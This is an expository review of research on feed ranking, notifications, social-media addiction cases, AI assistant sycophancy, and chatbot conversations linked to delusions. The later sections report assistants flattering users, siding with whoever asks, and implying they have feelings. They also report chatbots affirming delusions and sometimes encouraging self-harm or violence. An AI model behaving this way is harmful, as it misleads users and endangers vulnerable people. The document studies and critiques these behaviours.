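In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report a 2020 experiment in which they recorded the time about 2,000 American adults spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They paid one group $2.50 for each hour its members cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 39%, or 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, this group still spent 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which is good evidence of habit.

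Another group could set daily limits for each app, starting the following day. Without being paid to, 89% set limits, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. They would have no reason to pay for limits if their impulses never overrode their plans. Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to the results and estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day.

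Participants varied widely around that average. Self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones. Participants also consistently underestimated their own future use. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people avoid a feed that would leave them worse off. Underestimation weakens that reassurance, because someone who expects to watch two videos but watches ten may keep opening feed B.

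The measured harm was much smaller than the overuse. Paying people to cut back raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they could concentrate better. Effects on happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were not statistically significant. People can overuse social media and still be much better off for having it. Allcott and colleagues value the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year across the United States, while estimates of what users gain from a single platform range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion.

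These figures come from adult volunteers studied for a few months, before short videos took over most feeds. The researchers walked participants through setting their limits, so a similar tool that users had to find in a settings menu would probably have less effect. Reweighting the sample to match the country's population made the estimated self-control problem larger.

### What do people say they want to see?

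Overuse concerns how much people consume, but ranking also determines what they consume. To compare the two kinds of preference, Milli and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users in February 2023: the first ten that Twitter's ranking would have shown the user, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about every tweet.

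The engagement-ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users rated the ranked set slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18).

Milli and colleagues then re-sorted the tweets by what each user had said they wanted. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the user's opponents stayed about the same. The test was limited, with only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, but it shows a weakness in reflective endorsement as a standard, because people can judge on reflection what wastes their own time and still endorse tweets that express contempt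 for others.

### Does the feed change its users?

The largest early experiments suggested that feeds affect behaviour far more than opinion. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to move consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more untrustworthy content, but after three months their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes had not changed significantly. Related experiments that removed reshared posts, or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, also found no effect on attitudes.

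However, turning off a ranked feed may not reveal the effects it has already had. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in summer 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the ranking off for people who already had it changed none of these views.

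This seems to be because the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. Neither switch measurably changed party loyalty or dislike of the other party. The quarter of the sample who began on the chronological feed were also unusual, since they had rejected the default. But Gauthier and colleagues give a good reason not to treat the Meta results as proof that feeds don't affect opinions. A study that took assistants away from long-standing users for a month could miss lasting effects in the same way.

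Other researchers kept the ranking but changed which posts it placed higher. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to identify hostile political posts in the X feeds of 1,256 people. After three days of observation, they used a browser extension to move such posts down or up for a week. Moving the posts down warmed people's feelings towards the other party by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale, while showing more of them cooled those feelings by 2.5 degrees. People felt less angry and sad while reading feeds with the hostile posts moved down, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

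The preprint found no significant effect on engagement. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the version published in 2025, reports that people with the calmer feed spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes.

A longer experiment found that platforms may lose little business by improving their feeds. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X, for six months around the 2024 election. Some alternatives promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and one added reliable news. Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. Daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by 19 on X.

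The benefits were small too. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, and users reported slightly fewer good experiences. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw the old feeds on their phones. Even so, the results suggest that a company can change its ranking to serve other goals without losing much of its users' attention, at least on these platforms.

### The addiction trials

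American courts have begun to treat holding users' attention as a possible design fault. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in how they designed Instagram and YouTube, and awarded $6 million in damages to a young woman who said she had become addicted to the platforms as a child. Her case was the first of thousands of pending social media addiction cases to reach trial, according to Allcott and colleagues. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies appealed in July, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

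One jury's verdict about one plaintiff is weak evidence of how often feeds harm people, and it may be overturned. The verdict matters for assistants because it concerned the product's design rather than the content of particular posts. A social network can point out that other people wrote the posts, but the maker of an assistant can't use that defense because its own model writes every reply.

Courts will also need a way to distinguish addictive features from merely good ones, since both increase use. Allcott and colleagues suggest asking whether people would choose in advance to go without the feature. The same question can be asked about an assistant that ends each answer by offering to do more.

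### Interruption

Users mostly have to open a feed to see it, but notifications appear without any action from them. Kleinberg and colleagues briefly discuss content that reaches people unasked, such as a video embedded in another site. In their model, such content removes the considered side's chance to decline the visit. The user in the last row of the table above avoided a loss by staying away. If a notification draws them in anyway, they lose 0.5 on average each time, and the company records five more views.

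Experiments on phones suggest that interruptions themselves impair attention. In *The Attentional Cost of Receiving a Cell Phone Notification*, Stothart, Mitchum and Yehnert (2015) gave people a task that required sustained attention. People made more errors when their phones received calls or texts, even though they did not pick up the phone.

Delivering phone notifications in batches may work better than silencing them all. *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) describes a two-week trial with 237 people in India. Those who received their notifications in three daily batches reported better attention and mood and felt more in control of their phones. Those who received none gained little and felt more anxious about missing something. The trial was short and relied on self-reports, and participants knew which arrangement they had.

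There is weaker evidence for the stronger claim that a silent phone impairs thinking just by being nearby. In *Brain Drain* (2017), Ward, Duke and colleagues reported that people did better on tests of mental capacity when their phones were in another room than when they were on the desk. Ruiz Pardo and Minda (2022) repeated part of the study and did not find the effect. So there is little reason to worry about a home speaker while it is silent, but this doesn't apply to one that starts talking.

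Assistants that message first can do so in either of the ways Fitz and colleagues compared. ChatGPT's morning Pulse cards resemble a batch, while a task that runs on every new email may interrupt at any hour. Whether such messages are worth the interruption depends on how often they are useful. If each one takes a minute of attention and a useful one saves ten, at least one in ten must be useful for the user not to lose time. A company can't learn this share by measuring how many people open its messages, because people have to open a message to find out whether it is useful.

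### From feeds to assistants

The gap between impulse and considered choice should also exist with AI assistants, since it depends on the user and on what the company measures, and hardly at all on the product's intelligence. Offers of an easy follow-up task can also make people want to keep using an assistant. Kleinberg and colleagues say that showing people several options raises the chance that at least one will appeal to their impulses. They were thinking of video thumbnails, but a row of suggested follow-up questions works in much the same way.

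The findings on political hostility carry over less well to assistants. A ranking system picks from millions of other people's posts, many of them angry, and promotes the angry ones because they get replies. An assistant writes for one reader and has no pool of angry posts to promote. The evidence on ratings suggests that it is more likely to keep that reader's attention by agreeing with them.

Feeds and assistants also differ in social pressure. Allcott and colleagues cite research finding that many people stay on social media partly because everyone else is there, even though they would prefer the platform did not exist. Someone who gives up an assistant does not lose touch with friends who use it, which should make leaving easier. But the assistant's memory of the user makes leaving harder, because a new assistant would start without it.

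The largest difference between feeds and assistants is that an assistant completes tasks. Half an hour with an assistant may replace an afternoon of paperwork, while an extra half hour on a feed is lost. Time spent is therefore an even worse measure of value for assistants than for feeds, and it can mislead in either direction. A longer session might mean that the assistant was captivating or slow, or that the user brought it a harder problem.

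An assistant can save people time and then take some of it back. Suppose a tax form takes forty minutes alone and ten with an assistant. The assistant then offers to compare pension plans, and the user spends fifteen minutes on a comparison they would not have chosen in advance. They are still fifteen minutes ahead, so they have good reason to be grateful and to come back tomorrow. But they have lost half the time the assistant could have saved them, and the company records a session of twenty-five minutes instead of ten.

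This is easier to measure with tasks. Nothing in a feed marks where the wanted part of a session ends and the overrun begins, but a tax form has an end, so a developer could count what happens after it and ask users whether they were glad of it. That would not work for the retired novelist who talks to his assistant every morning, because his conversations, like a feed, have no finishing point.

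## How often do assistants flatter users, and what does it change?

An assistant's excessive agreement can look like kindness, so researchers have looked for situations in which agreement is hard to justify. The best-known such study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026), tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, on three sets of text written by real people.

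The first set held 3,027 requests for personal advice, each paired with a human answer. The second held 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a dispute and strangers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Voters had blamed the writer in all 2,000 posts. The third held 6,560 sentences about doing something potentially harmful, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a university form.

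For the first and third sets, Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to label each reply, then calculated the share that approved of the user's action among replies that clearly approved or disapproved. On the advice requests, humans approved in 39% of such replies and the models in 87% on average. The models also approved of 47% of the harmful actions. For the Reddit posts, the models cleared the writer in 51% of cases when they had to give only a verdict, and in 56% when they could answer at length.

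### What does "49% more often" mean?

The paper's summary says that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This is a difference in percentage points. On the advice requests, the models approved 87% of the time and humans 39%, a gap of 48 points, but in ordinary English the models approved 123% more often. The 49 appears to be the average of the gaps for the three sets, which are 48, 51 and 47 points. Only the first gap compares models with people who could have either approved or disapproved. The human rate on the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers picked posts whose writers had been blamed, and the results table for the harmful actions includes no human answers.

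The percentages also leave out most of the models' replies. In the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 57% to 86% of replies to the advice requests, depending on the model, were neutral or approved only by implication, as were 69% of the human replies. The researchers excluded these because human annotators could not reliably tell the two kinds apart. When they are included, the models openly approved in about 25% of all replies and humans in 12%, while humans openly disapproved in 19% and the models in 3%. The models approved of people's choices more often than humans did, but the larger difference was in how rarely they disapproved.

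Including the neutral replies matters even more for the harmful actions. GPT-5's 57% approval rate excludes them, and it openly approved in only 284 of about 6,400 replies. Across the 11 models, open approval made up between 4% and 18% of all replies. Some of the "harmful" sentences are also fairly mild. In one, a person says that since they don't have to do anything, they won't do anything, and GPT-5 replied, "That's a powerful realization."

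More capable models were not less sycophantic in these tests. GPT-5 and GPT-4o both approved in 91% of their clear replies to the advice requests, and the larger of two Mistral models approved more often than the smaller one.

### How common is it in real conversations?

Requests copied from Reddit may not resemble what people type to an assistant. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examines actual conversations with Claude. An automated classifier picked out about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, roughly 6% of a random sample taken in March and April 2026. A Claude model then judged whether the assistant had been willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as far as they deserved, and spoken frankly.

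The study found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, rising to 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up only 12% of the guidance conversations but, on these figures, about a third of the sycophantic ones. Claude often agreed that a partner or friend was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account, and sometimes helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user argued back, compared with 9% where they did not, and people argued back most often about relationships.

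The 87% and 9% figures are compatible because the two studies counted different things. Cheng and colleagues counted any clear approval, deserved or not, and ignored neutral replies. Anthropic counted only agreement that its grader considered excessive, as a share of all guidance conversations, including many about medication or careers where there may have been little to flatter. Anthropic's figure is closer to what a typical user meets, but it comes from a company grading its own product with its own model, and staff checked only a small share of the grades by hand. The figure for spirituality is probably the least certain, since it is hard to say how much agreement is too much when someone asks what a dream meant.

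Anthropic used the findings in training. It wrote artificial conversations about relationships that imitated the ways users push back. Claude produced two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded the replies. Anthropic then tested its next model, Opus 4.7, on the openings of real conversations in which earlier models had flattered the user. On relationship questions, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Other things changed between the two models, so Anthropic does not attribute all of the improvement to the new training data.

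### Are the apps worse than the models?

Nearly all academic studies access a model through its API, which developers use to build it into their own software. Most people instead use an app or website, where the company adds its own system prompt and other features. In November 2026, Klem and Peters compared the two kinds of access for ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*.

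They used posts from the same Reddit forum and looked for four behaviours: validating the user's feelings or conduct, softening criticism, accepting the user's account of the situation without question, and siding with whoever happened to be asking. Averaged over the four, the rates were:

| Model | Consumer app | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek | 60.5% | 68.3% |
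| Gemini | 57.4% | 47.1% |

For three of the four products, tests through the API understate how much flattery the public gets. Klem and Peters suspect that companies instruct their apps to be warm, but they could not see those instructions. DeepSeek's rate is lower in the app because of one behaviour, siding with whoever asks. The researchers tested for this by giving each model the same quarrel twice, told once by each party. DeepSeek cleared both parties of blame in 82% of quarrels through the API and 43% in the app.

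Assistants flatter people's work as well as their conduct. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, with no special instructions. They asked it for feedback on poems, arguments and mathematical work, with and without a remark that the user had written the piece. When the two sets of feedback differed in tone, the supposed author got the more positive feedback 80% of the time. The figure was 95% when the user said they really liked the piece. A system prompt telling the model to put accuracy before agreement lowered both figures to about 65%, where 50% would mean no bias. Sharma and colleagues found the same bias in the assistants of 2023, so three years of progress have not removed it.

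### Is Reddit a fair judge?

Much of this evidence depends on the opinions of strangers on Reddit. They supplied the verdicts on the disputes and nearly all the human answers to the advice requests, since only 39 of the 3,027 answers came from professional columnists. Top-voted comments are not a random sample of human advice, because readers reward blunt and entertaining replies. One human answer in the study reads, "You're not just selfish. You're deluded." A friend would probably have approved more often than 39% of the time. The comparison shows that assistants are gentler than strangers on the internet, which may not be a bad thing.

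Like the assistant, the Reddit voters hear only one side of a quarrel, and their norms are those of a particular, mostly American community. Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with judgments from paid online workers and reached similar conclusions, which makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to Reddit's users. Still, the majority in either group can be wrong about a quarrel.

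A model choosing verdicts by coin toss would clear 50% of the blamed writers, almost exactly the 51% that Cheng and colleagues found, so that figure alone can't distinguish flattery from poor judgment. A better test is to present the same quarrel from each side, because this doesn't require anyone to decide who was right. A model tossing coins would clear both parties 25% of the time, so DeepSeek's 82% is strong evidence of bias towards the person asking. Naveed and Fain ran the same test on GPT-5.4-mini and got 25%, which gives no sign of such a bias. The test assumes that somebody is to blame, though, and in some quarrels nobody is.

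Reddit's verdicts are therefore reasonable for comparing models, but they are a poor guide to how often an assistant should agree with users.

Some of what these tests count as sycophancy is also good advice. In one of Klem and Peters' examples, a man is uneasy about how close his wife has become to a male colleague, and DeepSeek responds that it is natural to feel a bit jealous. The test counts this as validation, but it is true, it does no harm, and he may listen better to whatever comes next. Klem and Peters accept that validation and gentle wording can be ordinary politeness.

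Validation helps when it is accurate, as when an assistant reassures someone who blames herself for something that was not her fault. It also helps when it acknowledges a feeling but leaves the action open to criticism. For example, an assistant could reasonably tell a novelist that it must have stung to hear his daughter disliked chapter three. If it adds that he is right to stop speaking to her, it is approving a decision it knows almost nothing about.

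### What does one conversation change?

Cheng and colleagues tested how flattery affects people in three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In the first two, participants imagined being the person whom voters had blamed in one of four Reddit disputes. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the voters. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight turns. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table gives the difference in ratings between participants who received sycophantic replies and those who received critical ones.

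| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, source varied | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The smaller effects in the live chat matter more, since people presumably hold firmer views about their own quarrels than about invented ones. A full point on a seven-point scale is still a large change for one short conversation.

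Neither a neutral tone nor an AI label protected participants. In the first experiment, half the replies were warm and chatty and half were neutral and machine-like, and the tone made no significant difference to either rating. In the second, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants who were told it was an AI trusted it less and rated its advice lower, but it influenced them just as much. Those who thought their adviser was objective were influenced more.

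Participants also rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted their source more, and were about 13% more inclined to come back with similar questions. Training on approval can amplify this preference.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral comparison group. According to the preprint, the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. The results therefore cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from condemnation. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval.

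In the live chat, it is also unclear who was in the wrong, because the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts, such as leaving a sibling off a party list. Some participants who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The result is still troubling, because people adopted an opinion that the researchers had fixed before the chat began. The flattering version did little to help them notice this, since fewer than one in ten of its replies mentioned how the other person might see things. When given the same conversations, the ordinary versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5 approved of users' actions about as often as the version instructed to flatter.

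In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including two researchers from the earlier Science study, had 1,099 people discuss conflicts with either a sycophantic or a neutral assistant. After one conversation, people who used the sycophantic assistant did not blame the other person more or consider their perspective less than people who used the neutral one. This suggests that some of the difference in the Science study came from its comparison assistant, which condemned people. It doesn't overturn the earlier result, because blame and willingness to apologise are different measures.

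### Does it change opinions or work?

There is some evidence that flattery hardens political views. For a September 2025 preprint, Rathje, Ye and colleagues asked people how strongly they held their opinions on subjects such as gun control, then randomly assigned them to talk with different chatbots. They reported that sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and left them overconfident, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*.

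Naveed and Fain looked for a similar effect on milder questions, including the four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics. Their 200 participants talked to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, ranging from one told to put accuracy first to one told to agree with nearly everything. People changed their rating in about 37% of discussions, whichever version they used. But they became less confident in 14% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 4% for the model with no special instructions. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a moderate effect on opinion. It also measured how often people changed their rating, while Rathje and colleagues measured how extreme their views became, so both results can be right.

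The same researchers asked 198 other people to write two short complaint emails, one to a shop and one to a property manager, then get feedback from the assistant and revise them. The drafts improved by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale with every version of the assistant, and flattery made no detectable difference to final quality. Most adults can already write emails like these, whereas a novelist who relies on the feedback to decide whether a chapter works has more to lose from flattery.

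In the policy discussions, participants rated the accuracy-first version 3.66 out of 5 for respect, even though its instructions told it to be respectful, and the most flattering version 4.47. But the two versions told to flatter scored no better than the ordinary model. People seem to dislike an assistant that stops agreeing with them more than they enjoy one that becomes more agreeable. This gives developers a reason to leave flattery in but little reason to add more.

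### Three weeks of agreement

People return to assistants for months, so a single conversation is a limited test. Ibrahim and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 Americans in early 2026, all using GPT-4o. The first confirmed that people seek comfort and reassurance mainly from friends and family, and much less from AI. In the second, a sycophantic assistant provided more of both than a neutral one, but its practical advice seemed no more useful. In the third, people who had just talked to the sycophantic version expected that making a friend or relative understand them would take slightly more effort (d = 0.18), and they felt less need to discuss the matter further.

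The fourth study was a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version. The researchers chose topics where agreement might do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Over the three weeks, people with the sycophantic assistant rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one (d = 0.20). Time spent with other people did not differ.

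An effect of that size is hard to see in any one person. If one person is picked at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic assistant will be less satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Satisfaction was also an exploratory measure. Three of the trial's four main outcomes showed no significant difference from the neutral assistant: how well people felt others understood them, their intellectual humility, and whether they rated themselves above average.

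The fourth main outcome did change. People usually preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but with the sycophantic assistant that preference was 0.37 points weaker out of 7. They also felt almost as well understood by the assistant as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for those who had the neutral version. Ibrahim and colleagues think this explains the lower satisfaction, because friends seem less understanding next to an assistant that always understands. Their statistical analysis fits that explanation, but it remains a hypothesis because they did not vary the feeling of being understood on its own.

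The figures above compare the sycophantic assistant with the neutral one, so they show what flattery adds to a conversation with an AI, but not whether people would have been better off without either assistant. The trial also had a group with no AI, but comparing it with the other groups only partly answers that question. The no-AI group completed the first and last surveys and did nothing in between, while the others spent three weeks talking through their problems, so any difference could be due to the talking.

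In the fifth study, 500 people tried all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it mostly said that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than those who chose another version to say it gave the most useful advice. People chose after only three turns of conversation, so the result is better evidence of what they enjoy than of what they would endorse on reflection.

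### Does a small effect become a lasting harm?

The studies provide fairly strong evidence that an assistant's verdict on a quarrel affects how people see the quarrel minutes later. Several further steps would have to hold for this to cause lasting harm, and there is little evidence for each.

Cheng and colleagues measured willingness to apologise, but did not check whether anyone later did. Their nearest measure of behaviour was a message that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. That is a big difference, but participants were writing to an imaginary relative, so they risked nothing by apologising. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, the one measure of social behaviour, time spent with others, did not change.

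The effect would also have to last or grow. Over the weeks of the trial, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic assistant, but the shift in where they preferred to seek advice appeared early and then stayed about the same. Nobody knows whether that shift faded after the trial ended. The trial may understate the effect of a real assistant, because the researchers wiped the trial assistant's memory after every conversation. It may also overstate the effect, because few people normally discuss a dozen questionable decisions in three weeks.

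Ibrahim and colleagues argue that even small effects matter when hundreds of millions of people use these systems. That is correct if the average effect is real and lasting, but a large number of users doesn't make the effect more certain. A difference of 0.19 points on an exploratory measure could easily shrink in a replication. The trial also found no vulnerable group in which the harm was concentrated. People with weaker social ties were affected no more than others, although a general sample would contain few people in serious trouble, such as those whose delusions an assistant reinforces.

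A stronger argument for concern is that some decisions are hard to reverse, so flattery can do harm even if its effect fades. If an assistant convinces someone that they were right, and they send a message that ends a friendship, it makes little difference that they would have felt less sure a few days later. People in the trial who had the sycophantic assistant reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. How often such decisions go badly is unknown, because all these studies relied on what users said about themselves or typed to an assistant. To find out, researchers would have to follow up months later with both the users and the other people affected.

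## How do long conversations end in delusion or crisis?

The average effects of flattery in a general sample are a poor guide to the rare conversations that go badly wrong. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies. It told a New York accountant that he was living in a computer simulation.

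Headlines often call this "AI psychosis", but the chat logs that researchers have studied mainly show delusions, which are beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence. Psychosis can also involve hallucinations and disorganised thought.

### The proposed loop

One explanation is that the user and the chatbot strengthen a false belief between them, in four steps:

1. The user offers an unusual belief, such as that the chatbot is conscious.
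2. The chatbot affirms the belief and adds to it.
3. Both messages stay in the context, the text that the model reads before writing each reply, and make further agreement likelier.
4. The user confides less in people who would object, so outside correction drops away.

After two hundred messages that treat a theory as true, the accumulated context makes the assistant likely to treat it as true again, whereas a friend who had heard the theory that many times would probably be worried.

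Chat logs show users offering such beliefs and chatbots elaborating on them, and researchers have directly tested the effect of a longer context. There is the least evidence for the loss of outside correction. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 adults in the United States who used chatbots for emotional support. One took problems to the chatbot instead of friends, for fear of wearing the friends out. That removes a chance of correction, but this participant wasn't deluded, and people who are already isolated may be more likely to confide in a chatbot.

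### What the chat logs contain

The most detailed evidence comes from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots and shared their chat logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 391,562 messages in those logs. Many participants came through a support group, the Human Line Project, and journalists referred others. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o. They excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, so the sample can show what happens in such conversations but not how common they are.

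The team, which included a psychiatrist, read the logs and wrote 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then read each message with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted, from 0 to 10. Most codes counted if they scored at least seven, but the codes about harm had to score at least nine. As a check, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves, and the model's labels matched their majority label 78% of the time. Agreement was barely better than chance on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities.

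About 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots implied that they had feelings or consciousness in 21% of their messages, and attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5%. The paper puts the share of chatbot messages with at least one marker of sycophancy above 70% in one place and above 80% in another. Both totals are hard to interpret because one marker is summarising what the user just said, which need not be flattery.

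Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply it was conscious. These are correlations, and users who are already absorbed may be more likely to declare love. One participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of a character.

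Two researchers manually checked every message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 suicidal and 82 violent ones. After suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. It discouraged violence after only 17% of the violent messages. The paper gives two figures, 17% and 33%, for how often the chatbot encouraged violence. These percentages are based on few messages from few people, one of whom died by suicide.

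### Which side keeps the belief going?

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used nearly the same set of messages to estimate how each delusional message affects later ones. Their model works with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, where adding 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7:

log-odds of a delusional message = speaker's baseline + lingering influence of both sides' earlier delusional messages

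Each delusional message adds some influence, which then fades. Its half-life is the number of turns before half of it has gone.

| Influence | Initial strength | Half-life (turns) | Average addition to log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

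A user's delusional message influences the chatbot strongly, but only about 5% of that influence remains two replies later. The chatbot's own delusional replies influence it much less at first, but 58% of that influence remains after two replies, so it accumulates. After a long unbroken run of delusional replies, their combined influence is about four times that of a single reply. For the average participant, a chatbot message had a baseline chance of about 7% of endorsing a delusion. In a quarter of chatbot messages, accumulated self-influence multiplied the odds of endorsing a delusion by at least 7.4, which on its own would raise that 7% chance to at least 36%.

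A model that simply stays consistent with what it has already written will continue a delusion, so a tendency to please the user may not be the main thing that sustains these conversations. Starting a new chat would clear the context, but an assistant with memory might bring the belief back.

When Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user from their model, it fitted the logs much worse. This supports a two-way loop, but shows only that the chatbot's messages help predict the user's later ones. A user entering a manic episode might talk about machine consciousness all evening. Both sides would keep producing delusional messages, and each side's messages would predict the other's, even if the user would have become just as deluded writing in a notebook.

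### Would it have happened anyway?

People built machines into their delusions long before chatbots existed. In 1919 a classic psychiatric paper described the delusion of an "influencing machine", with parts such as invisible wires running to the patient's bed. Radio and television later became material for delusions too, without necessarily causing the illness. Chatbots may also only supply material, and people whose friends have tired of a theory may seek out a chatbot because it will keep discussing it. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so some would become deluded while using it even if it had no effect on them.

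Case reports also cannot show how common these crises are. Fifty crises among ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025 would be one in 16 million, but that is not a usable rate because the reporters could count only the cases they found. To show whether chatbots raise the risk, even a complete count would need a comparison with similar people who did not use them.

Some users say that chatbots help them. Vecchione and colleagues' participants valued support that was immediate, cheap and non-judgmental, and one had stopped therapy because of the cost. But participants also described becoming dependent, and seeing their own lives in a distorted way because they heard only their side affirmed. All of them were using chatbots for support at least weekly when they joined the study, so the sample would miss people who had tried it and stopped. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial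 in which a purpose-built therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. The comparison group was on a waiting list, and the result may not carry over to a general-purpose assistant.

The evidence that chatbots prolong and elaborate delusions is stronger than the evidence that they start them. Prolonging and elaborating a delusion could still do serious harm. Mild delusional ideas are fairly common, and Mehta and colleagues note that clinically serious ones differ mainly in how firmly people hold them, how much they dwell on them and how much distress they cause. A chatbot that sustains an odd idea for weeks could affect all three. In *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Jared Moore, who led the chat-log study, said only that the products appear to encourage delusional spirals, or at least contribute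 to them.

Reinforcing someone's delusions to settle the question would be unethical. But companies already A/B test new versions of their models. Comparing how often users in each group show signs of mania would give much better evidence than case reports, without exposing anyone to a version they would not otherwise have received.

### How many users show signs of crisis?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the percentage of users who show each of three kinds of warning sign in a given week. The last column gives the number of people each percentage represents out of 800 million weekly users.

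| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
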